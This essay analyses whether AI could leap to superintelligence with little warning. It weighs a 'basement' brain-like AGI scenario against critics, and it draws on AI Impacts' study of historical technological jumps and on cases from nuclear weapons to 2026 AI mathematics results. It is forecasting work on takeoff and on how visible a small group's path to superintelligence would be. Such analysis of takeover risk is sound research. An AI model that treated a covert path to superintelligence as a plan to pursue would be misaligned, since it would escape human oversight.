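Christiano argues that weaker versions of a valuable technology attract money before the decisive one arrives, which should be true of any kind of AI. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, makes this case in the comments on Byrnes's essay. He expects the first working version of a brain-like method to be inefficient, perhaps needing 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody would use a large cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research.

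A thousand lifetimes at 3 × 10^23 operations each is 3 × 10^26 operations, a little less than Grok 4's training run used. So on Greenblatt's view, the new method would first succeed at about the scale of today's largest projects, and the first premise would hold until researchers had made the method more efficient.

Byrnes replies that progress would be slow only if some obstacle held the method back for a long time, and he can't see what that would be. The obstacle would have to let the system do impressive things but keep it from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of work. Greenblatt answers that the slow part is making the algorithm more efficient. He says language models have a simple core that someone could explain in 30 pages, but they still took many years of research.

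In a July 2026 addition, Byrnes argues that the long series of efficiency gains in language models comes from their dependence on data and compute, so a brain-like method would not need to repeat those gains. The argument is less convincing because no one has a brain-like method to examine.

Byrnes and Greenblatt also draw different lessons from Go. Greenblatt estimates from the training of AlphaGo Zero, a self-taught Go program, that going from a skilled human level to far beyond the best player takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. If a human-level system cost $13,000 to train, as Byrnes's figures imply, a superhuman one would cost between $400,000 and $4 million, and its developers could rent the chips the same week. If the human-level system instead took 3 × 10^26 operations, the superhuman one would need 18 to 180 times the compute of Grok 4's run, and its developers would have to wait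 for new data centers or better algorithms. The same learning curve could therefore produce a sudden takeoff or a slow one, depending on how much compute it takes to train the first human-level system.

Byrnes has a better reply to the claim that money would arrive early because a slightly worse version of a valuable product is usually valuable too. An early brain-like system would have to compete with language models that already do a great deal. If it had only the abilities of a small child, it would be a major scientific achievement but would fail commercially. A different method now has to be more capable before it earns money, so investors might ignore it until it was nearly finished.

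Greenblatt thinks developers would avoid this by combining the new method with language models, or by training it partly on human examples, so that it became useful earlier. Byrnes doubts that imitation would help. He argues that a person who hears something puzzling tries to understand it, and that a reflex to repeat the words would get in the way. Greenblatt answers that people do learn a lot from one another, whether or not one calls it imitation, and that an AI could do the same with far more data. Greenblatt seems right that developers would at least try these approaches, since they combine methods whenever doing so improves results.

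Greenblatt put the chance of the strict basement scenario, in which a small team with fewer than 32 H100-equivalents goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI, at about 3 percent. He gave about 10 percent to a broader possibility, that a sudden change of method produces a jump worth at least two years of AI progress before AI can fully automate AI research. Such a jump would be a surprise even if it came from a large group. He also thought that people working on AI safety tend to underrate such jumps.

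### What evolution and other architectures suggest

Evolution can keep only changes that help an animal right away. From this, one commenter on Byrnes's essay concludes that the brain's algorithm must consist of many innovations, perhaps 20, each useful by itself. If researchers had to find them one at a time, AI would improve in steps, and getting from the first impressive system to superintelligence could take a lot of work.

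Byrnes accepts that the brain has many parts but expects that a system with only some of them won't do anything language models can't already do. Another commenter supports this with the example of the steam engine. Engineers developed it gradually from cruder machines that also worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. This is a fair reply if researchers copy the brain. If they find the parts through their own experiments, they are more likely to build a series of working machines along the way, as the engineers did.

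Evolving the brain also took vastly more computing than one lifetime of learning. Cotra's 2020 report on biological comparisons put the computing done by all our ancestors' nervous systems at around 10^41 operations. Nobody expects engineers to repeat all of that, because evolution searches blindly. But even the midpoint between a lifetime and evolution on a logarithmic scale, about 3 × 10^32 operations, is roughly 600,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4. So even if a learning method needs as little compute as a child does, discovering it could take vastly more.

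Another objection is that researchers have built several alternatives to the transformer, such as Mamba and RWKV, which perform about as well but not much better. A commenter infers from this that all these architectures face the same limit and that most gains come from scale, and cites Millidge's view that machine learning has already "cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Someone else replied that the limit could come from the approach all these models share. That seems right, because developers train them all to predict text in much the same way. The results are good evidence that changing the architecture won't reduce compute much, but they don't test a different way of learning.

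A commenter who has modeled the basal ganglia, a set of structures deep in the brain, suggests that the cortex does roughly what a transformer does and that language models lack counterparts to the brain regions around it. If so, AGI would be a language model with some additions, and the companies with the best language models would probably build it first. Byrnes thinks AI researchers already know about those other regions and use whatever is useful in them.

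### Testing ideas and learning from the world

Even a very efficient learner needs something to learn from. AlphaZero could teach itself Go because the rules determine the winner and losing a game does no harm. Biology and business are closer to Narayanan's example of driving, with slow feedback and harmful mistakes that other people may notice.

Byrnes answers that superintelligence doesn't mean already knowing everything. His AI might know nothing about cryptocurrency because its training never covered it. It could then spend a day reading about it and experimenting with code, which would equal months or years of human study, and come to understand it better than any expert. People learn most of what they know from ordinary experience and from other people's writing, and a small group could supply an AI with plenty of both.

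This answer works well for skills that people have already written about, but less well for new discoveries in medicine or engineering, which need laboratories and materials. However, outsiders would see the group buying these only after it had a superintelligence, which is too late to count as a warning.

The cost of testing the learning method is a more serious problem for the basement scenario. If a good idea outperforms its rivals in a toy model, a few researchers can try thousands of ideas on one machine. But if it does so only after close to a human lifetime of training, each test costs about $630,000 at Carlsmith's estimate, and a thousand tests cost $630 million. The group would then need a great deal of capital to find the method, even if the finished method were cheap.

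### Who is paying for alternatives

Investors have begun to put large sums into companies that look beyond today's language models. Carmack's company, Keen Technologies, raised $20 million in 2022. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, raised $1 billion in 2024 and reportedly another $2 billion in 2025. It has revealed almost nothing about its methods, but Sutskever has said that current models generalize much worse than people do. Yann LeCun, who has argued for years that language models will not lead to human-level AI, left Meta and raised about $1 billion in 2026 for AMI Labs, which is trying to build AI that learns how the physical world works. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, also raised about $1 billion that year for Ineffable Intelligence, which plans to build AI that learns from its own experience instead of from human text.

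Together these companies have raised about $5 billion, a tenth of OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026 alone. That would still pay for a lot of training if a new method needed little compute. At $630,000 per human lifetime of training, $1 billion would pay for about 1,600 lifetimes.

This money is a visible buildup of capital, since the companies and their investors announce it or reporters find out. Outsiders can learn from it which well-known people are looking for a new method and roughly how many experiments they can afford, but not whether anyone has found one. Investors paid before there was a result, mostly because of the founders' reputations. The larger AI companies can also fund similar research from budgets so big that nobody outside would notice.

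If Byrnes is right, the group that succeeds may never need to raise such sums. He thinks AGI will come from researchers who experiment with toy models and publish their papers and code. Shortly before superintelligence, he expects, the winning method will probably be where probabilistic programming is today, with some enthusiasts and a few niche uses but ignored by most people. An outsider could read every paper leading up to the breakthrough and still have no reason to pick them out from thousands of others.

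## Past jumps in capability and the warning that preceded them

If a small group reached superintelligence on ordinary hardware, it would be one of the biggest jumps in the history of technology. History shows how often technologies have jumped ahead of their earlier trends and how much warning people had, but it can't settle whether this jump will happen.

### How AI Impacts counted jumps

The best-known count of such jumps is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts. It measures a jump, or discontinuity, in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new machine reaches 800, the record has risen by 100 years' worth of progress in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

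The study calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything longer large. It counts a jump as robust only if a researcher judged that the earlier trend was clear and the new result plainly broke from it.

To find examples of sudden progress, AI Impacts asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google for images of abrupt graphs, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. This produced about ninety suggestions. The researchers kept those with usable data and ended up with 38 trends, from the length of bridges to the strength of chess programs. Twenty had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate, and 12 had a large, robust one.

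Ten events caused all the large, robust jumps identified in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020): the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first nonstop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of World War I, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile, and a superconductor that worked at a record temperature.

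Many of these were jumps in something that few people had been trying to maximize. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles up when the previous record was about one mile, but Grace suspects such a gun had been feasible for some time and hadn't been worth building. Trends in a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other trends. Chess programs improved without any ten-year jumps between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend. This fits Christiano's view that an industry rarely overlooks a big improvement in something its customers pay for.

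### Objections to the study

AI Impacts went looking for jumps, so it probably found more than a random sample would contain. It acknowledges this and treats its figures as a loose upper bound. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to correct for this bias in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list not compiled with jumps in mind. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, and guessed that about four would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests. His assessments were less strict because he mostly relied on each technology's Wikipedia entry and his own judgment.

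The size of a jump also depends on which curve the researcher draws through the earlier points. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But Royal Navy ships had been growing faster than exponentially, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of a curve that fits them better.

Measuring jumps in years of progress is a more serious problem for this topic, because it makes them look small in a field that is already moving fast. A commenter on Sempere's post imagined a secret American AI project that had spent a trillion dollars when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. At the rate AI training was growing then, that 10,000-fold leap in spending equalled slightly less than four years of progress, too little to count as even a moderate discontinuity. Similarly, if AI made ten years of progress in one year, the discontinuity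 would be nine years. If the developer released a better model every month that year, no single model would be far ahead of the one before. The study could therefore class a sudden takeoff as continuous progress.

Sharp changes in the rate of progress resemble a takeoff more than single jumps do, and Grace found at least one such change in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of those 15, a change in rate coincided with a discontinuity. If that pattern is real, a jump is a warning that more fast progress is coming, though Grace describes it as a quick observation that someone should check.

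Another commenter asked whose point of view matters. European shipbuilders saw ships improve gradually, but the Aztecs did not.

### Nuclear weapons

Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives per kilogram roughly quadrupled. In 1945 nuclear weapons multiplied it by more than 2,000. AI Impacts counts this jump as about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate.

The science behind the atomic bomb was public at first. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium nucleus had split. In the spring of 1939 physicists in Paris and New York found that each split releases more neutrons, which can split more nuclei. Physicists published about a hundred papers on fission that year, so anyone who read their journals could know that a bomb might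 be possible six years before one existed.

The public could have learned of the idea behind the atomic bomb in 1939, but the spending came later and was secret, so people could not follow the buildup after 1942. Grace puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably a sharp increase over earlier spending on explosives.

Experts were badly wrong about atomic energy before 1939 and still unsure afterward. Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933. After the discovery of fission, the main uncertainty was how much uranium a bomb would need. Early estimates for ordinary uranium ran to tons, but in 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that about a kilogram of one rare form, uranium-235, might be enough. The true figure was tens of kilograms, but their calculation helped persuade the British government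 that a bomb was practical. Two people's calculation had greatly reduced the estimated requirements for a decisive technology, and nobody outside could have seen that happen.

As Yudkowsky points out, nobody had a weaker atomic bomb first. This is because a chain reaction dies out unless there is enough material in one place, so a bomb with half the necessary uranium would produce no nuclear explosion, rather than a smaller one. The closest thing to an earlier version was the reactor that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, which at first produced half a watt.

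The jump in explosive power from nuclear weapons may disappear if one measures it per dollar instead of per kilogram. AI Impacts found no clear sign that nuclear weapons made explosive power cheaper, though it calls the evidence weak. This supports Christiano's argument a little, since buyers usually care about cost. But governments wanted a bomb light enough for one plane to carry, and explosive power per kilogram did jump.

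### AlphaGo

Before AlphaGo, the best Go programs could beat strong professionals only with a head start of about four stones. In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 with no head start. The *Nature* paper on AlphaGo rated the program's strongest version at 3,140 and Crazy Stone, one of the best older programs, at 1,929. On that scale, a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

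Most of AlphaGo's gain in playing strength came from its method. A commenter on Sempere's post attributes the gain to a jump in resources, but the ratings don't support this very well. A version running on one machine with eight GPUs still scored 2,890, so the extra hardware used during play accounts for only about 250 of the 1,200 points gained. Training the networks took 50 GPUs about four weeks, which plenty of companies could have afforded, although DeepMind's staff and earlier experiments cost far more.

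Observers could see Google's spending on DeepMind but could not infer from it that progress in Go was coming. Published research was a better clue. In December 2014, a group from the University of Toronto, Google and DeepMind described a neural network that predicted an expert's next move without looking ahead. It beat an older program, GNU Go, in 97 percent of games. Combining such a network with the search methods of existing programs was an obvious next step, and other groups, including one at Facebook, were working on it too.

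Even so, AlphaGo surprised Go experts. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, had guessed in 2014 that a program might need another ten years to beat a top professional. Lee Sedol expected to win at least four of his five games against AlphaGo in March 2016, but won only one.

AI Impacts' study includes chess but not Go. This is an important gap because the group itself had called Go "a particularly important one" to check, according to Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress*. The study's finding that AI trends were smooth comes from only two trends.

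### DeepSeek's R1

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a downloadable reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. A week later, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent in a day, erasing almost $600 billion of its market value. Investors had read that DeepSeek trained its model for less than $6 million, and some concluded that powerful AI would need far fewer chips.

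That figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it built R1. The company multiplied 2.79 million hours of chip use by a rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.6 million. DeepSeek states in the report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the further training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later priced at $294,000. If final training took between a tenth and a quarter of DeepSeek's research compute, as at the three companies that Denain and Wu examined, the full research compute would have cost about $24 million to $59 million at the same rental price.

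DeepSeek also drew on years of hardware purchases. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2021, before the United States restricted their export to China. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 newer chips, including weaker versions made for the Chinese market.

Outsiders could have known about much of this. High-Flyer had described its clusters publicly, and Chinese journalists had written about them by 2023. DeepSeek released a preview of R1 in November 2024 and V3, with the $5.6 million figure, in late December. The stock market reacted a month later. Specialists were much less surprised. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that V3's cost roughly fit the trend of falling training costs, although as a competitor he had an interest in saying so.

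R1 was surprising because of who built it and how cheaply. It did not advance the best capability in the world, since OpenAI had previewed o1 four months earlier. V3's training run used about 3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold at which companies must notify the EU, so a reporting rule of that kind would have given no warning.

### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The test puts an AI in small interactive environments whose rules and goals it must work out for itself. People could solve all of them, but the best AI models scored under 1 percent. On September 3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup in a run that cost $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 70.3 percent in November, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted.

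Part of this jump comes from how the test is scored. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a model earns points only for levels it completes, and earns more if it uses fewer actions relative to people. A model that has worked out most of a level's rules but can't finish the level scores the same on it as one that has understood nothing. Models could therefore have been improving for some time before their scores rose.

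The software around a model also made a large difference. Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup and 99.9 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models. GPT-6.2 Astra later reached 100 percent, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's 37-point gain without retraining is a small example of an overhang, because the model already had the ability and needed only better software to use it.

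The inputs were as public as any in AI. OpenAI had announced enormous compute commitments, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of research and "big bets" on several kinds of training. But nobody could have predicted a score of 62.7 percent from a list of data centers. Outsiders had about a month's notice that a strong model was coming, because OpenAI had announced mathematical results from an internal version of Astra at the end of July.

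Few experts had made forecasts for such a new test, so there is less evidence about how surprised they were. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) is a useful reaction because Gary Marcus has criticized the field's claims for years. He found the system impressive and quoted ARC Prize's finding that it surpassed human performance on 96 percent of levels. He did not accept the result as proof of AGI, and he expected the system to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

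### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

AI's results in mathematics are the largest of these recent jumps. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. Among the top 300, AI systems or people working with them resolved 88 in 2026, and people working without AI resolved seven.

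Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) puts this at about 25 years of progress in six months. The jump is larger when measured against AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, which gives well-known conjectures a half-life of about 100 years before AI, meaning that half remained open after a century. At that rate, resolving 32 percent of a list would take about 56 years. The comparison is rough because the two lists contain different problems, but both estimates fall in the range that AI Impacts calls moderate.

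Weaker results preceded Astra's and were front-page news, starting with the mathematical olympiad results of July 2025. Early in 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that an olympiad gold medal was still "a pretty good baseline" for the hardest problems AI could solve. In May an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture, as The Washington Post (2026) reported. In July Claude Fable 5 resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, and Fortune (2026) called the result the latest in a series of breakthroughs. Astra's ten results followed less than two weeks later and cost under $2,000 each. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried without success.

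OpenAI's October 6 release covered 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that its model had attempted about 4,000, and they very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the total is between $400,000 and $4 million. That is at most 42 minutes of OpenAI's compute budget for 2026, although at least one of the biggest results took more computing than the standard procedure. The discoveries cost little compared with the billions of dollars that OpenAI had publicly spent over years to build a model that could make them.

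Many mathematicians were shocked despite 15 months of increasingly strong signs. In August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) could still describe AI's greatest successes as answers to questions from a single mathematician, Paul Erdős. According to a guess in a comment published by Understanding AI, Astra solved at most 1 to 5 percent of the conjectures OpenAI gave it. In October the share was about 9 percent, across most broad areas of mathematics.

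Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected responses in the days after the release. Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one result, a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned to find a trick from his own research in the solutions to two unrelated problems.

A jump in one field can leave the rest of the world unchanged for a while. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he thought some would come once people understood the ideas.

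### Smooth inputs and abrupt abilities

In most of these cases, resources grew steadily for years and then an ability appeared within months. Grace's account of the first transatlantic flight shows how gradual progress can produce such a jump. Airplanes gained speed and range a little at a time, but they could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. By then they were four times as fast as ships, so the first flight added all the progress in speed since 1903 to the record in one day.

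Long proofs have a similar threshold. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps in a row, a single uncorrected mistake ruins it, and each new model makes half as many mistakes as the last.

| Chance of a mistake at each step | Chance of a correct 100-step proof |
|---|---|
| 8% | 0.02% |
| 4% | 1.7% |
| 2% | 13% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 61% |

The models in the table improve at a constant rate, but someone who counts only finished proofs would see almost no progress for two generations and then a sudden jump. The numbers are only an illustration, since real models can go back and correct mistakes, but the same pattern should appear in any long task that is worthless until it is finished.

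People can sometimes predict such a jump if they watch the right measure. Grace thinks someone who followed the speed of rockets in the 1950s could have forecast the jump in how fast a weapon could cross the Atlantic, because a missile has to travel very fast to get that far at all. People could predict a jump in proofs the same way, by tracking mistakes per step. For a takeoff, the corresponding measure might be how long an AI can do research before it needs help, and companies have the best data on that. An outsider would also need to know the threshold for superintelligence, which is very hard to determine, unlike the width of the Atlantic.

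### Did any jump come from nowhere?

A takeoff with no warning would need a large jump in capability preceded by neither large inputs nor weaker versions. None of the five cases fits that description. The last column of the table counts from the first clear public sign, and identifying that sign is partly a matter of judgment.

| Case | Inputs before the jump | Weaker versions before the jump | Public notice |
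|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very large, but secret | A reactor, also secret | 6½ years |
| AlphaGo | A well-funded lab, modest computing | Networks that predicted moves | 13 months |
| DeepSeek's R1 | Thousands of chips, partly public | A preview of R1, then V3 | 2 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Some of the largest budgets in AI, public | Earlier models, nearly all at zero | 1 month |
| Mathematics | Some of the largest budgets in AI, public | Olympiad medals, then single conjectures | 15 months |

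The closest case, from AI Impacts' list, is the discovery of high-temperature superconductors. Physicists had thought the standard theory ruled out superconductors that worked above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's Zurich laboratory, found a ceramic that superconducted at around that limit, when few others were trying ceramics. The next year another team reached more than 90 kelvin with a related material, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The inputs were tiny, and the only weaker version of the 90-kelvin material came a few months before it.

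This looks a lot like the discovery Byrnes expects in AI, and it shows that such discoveries can happen. But a record temperature is only one property of a material. The new ceramics are brittle and hard to make into wire, so engineers spent decades turning them into useful cables and magnets. Byrnes's scenario needs a similar jump in a system's overall ability, and AI Impacts found far fewer jumps of that kind.

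All these cases were also chosen because a jump took place, so they can't show how often inputs grew for years without a jump, as has happened so far with fusion power. They are better evidence that big jumps usually follow large inputs than that large inputs are a sign of a coming jump.

### Base rates and a first-ever event

No technology has yet taken over its own development, so there are no past takeoffs to count. When forecasters lack a direct precedent, they often start from a base rate, the frequency of an event in some broader class, and adjust it for how the case at hand differs.

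Katja Grace defends this approach in Filan's *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*. She argues that people rarely check the common claim that AI passes quickly from below human ability to far above it. Chess programs started at about amateur level and took around 50 years to become superhuman. Anyone who expects a jump in AI should be able to say what makes AI more prone to jumps than other technologies. Without such checks, a good story about an intelligence explosion can seem much more probable than it is.

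Adam Gleave, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, said in AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Adam Gleave* that he thought discontinuous progress in AI was extremely unlikely. He reasoned that AI had advanced through many small tricks and more compute, that well-funded companies were already spending billions on chips, and that anyone who trains an impressive system will usually have trained a nearly equal one first. The mathematics results partly support him, since weaker systems did come first. But the gap between an olympiad medal and hundreds of research problems was 15 months, which is short if governments need that time to act.

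Base rates also depend heavily on how one counts. AI Impacts found about one large, robust jump per thousand years in the average trend, which would give AI about a 1 percent chance in a decade. Sempere adjusted his own figures for AI in 2020 and guessed a 30 percent chance that it would ever make such a jump and, if so, a 2 percent chance each year, which comes to about 5 percent in a decade overall. But AI Impacts also found that 1.4 percent of new data points were large, robust jumps. AI now sets 50 new records very quickly, and if the same rate applied to them, there would be about an even chance that at least one was such a jump.

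Large, robust jumps were very rare in any given year, but on average they accounted for 14 percent of a trend's total progress. Measuring them against progress seems more sensible than measuring them against years, because if AI research sped up tenfold, a decade's worth of chances for a jump would fit into one year.

Sempere himself raised the deepest objection to his estimate, that it might apply only while people do the research. Human engineers set the pace of every trend in AI Impacts' study, and building longer bridges, for example, did not make them think faster. The historical rates are therefore reasonable evidence about whether people will stumble on a dramatically better learning method, but much weaker evidence about how fast AI would improve once it did most of the research itself.
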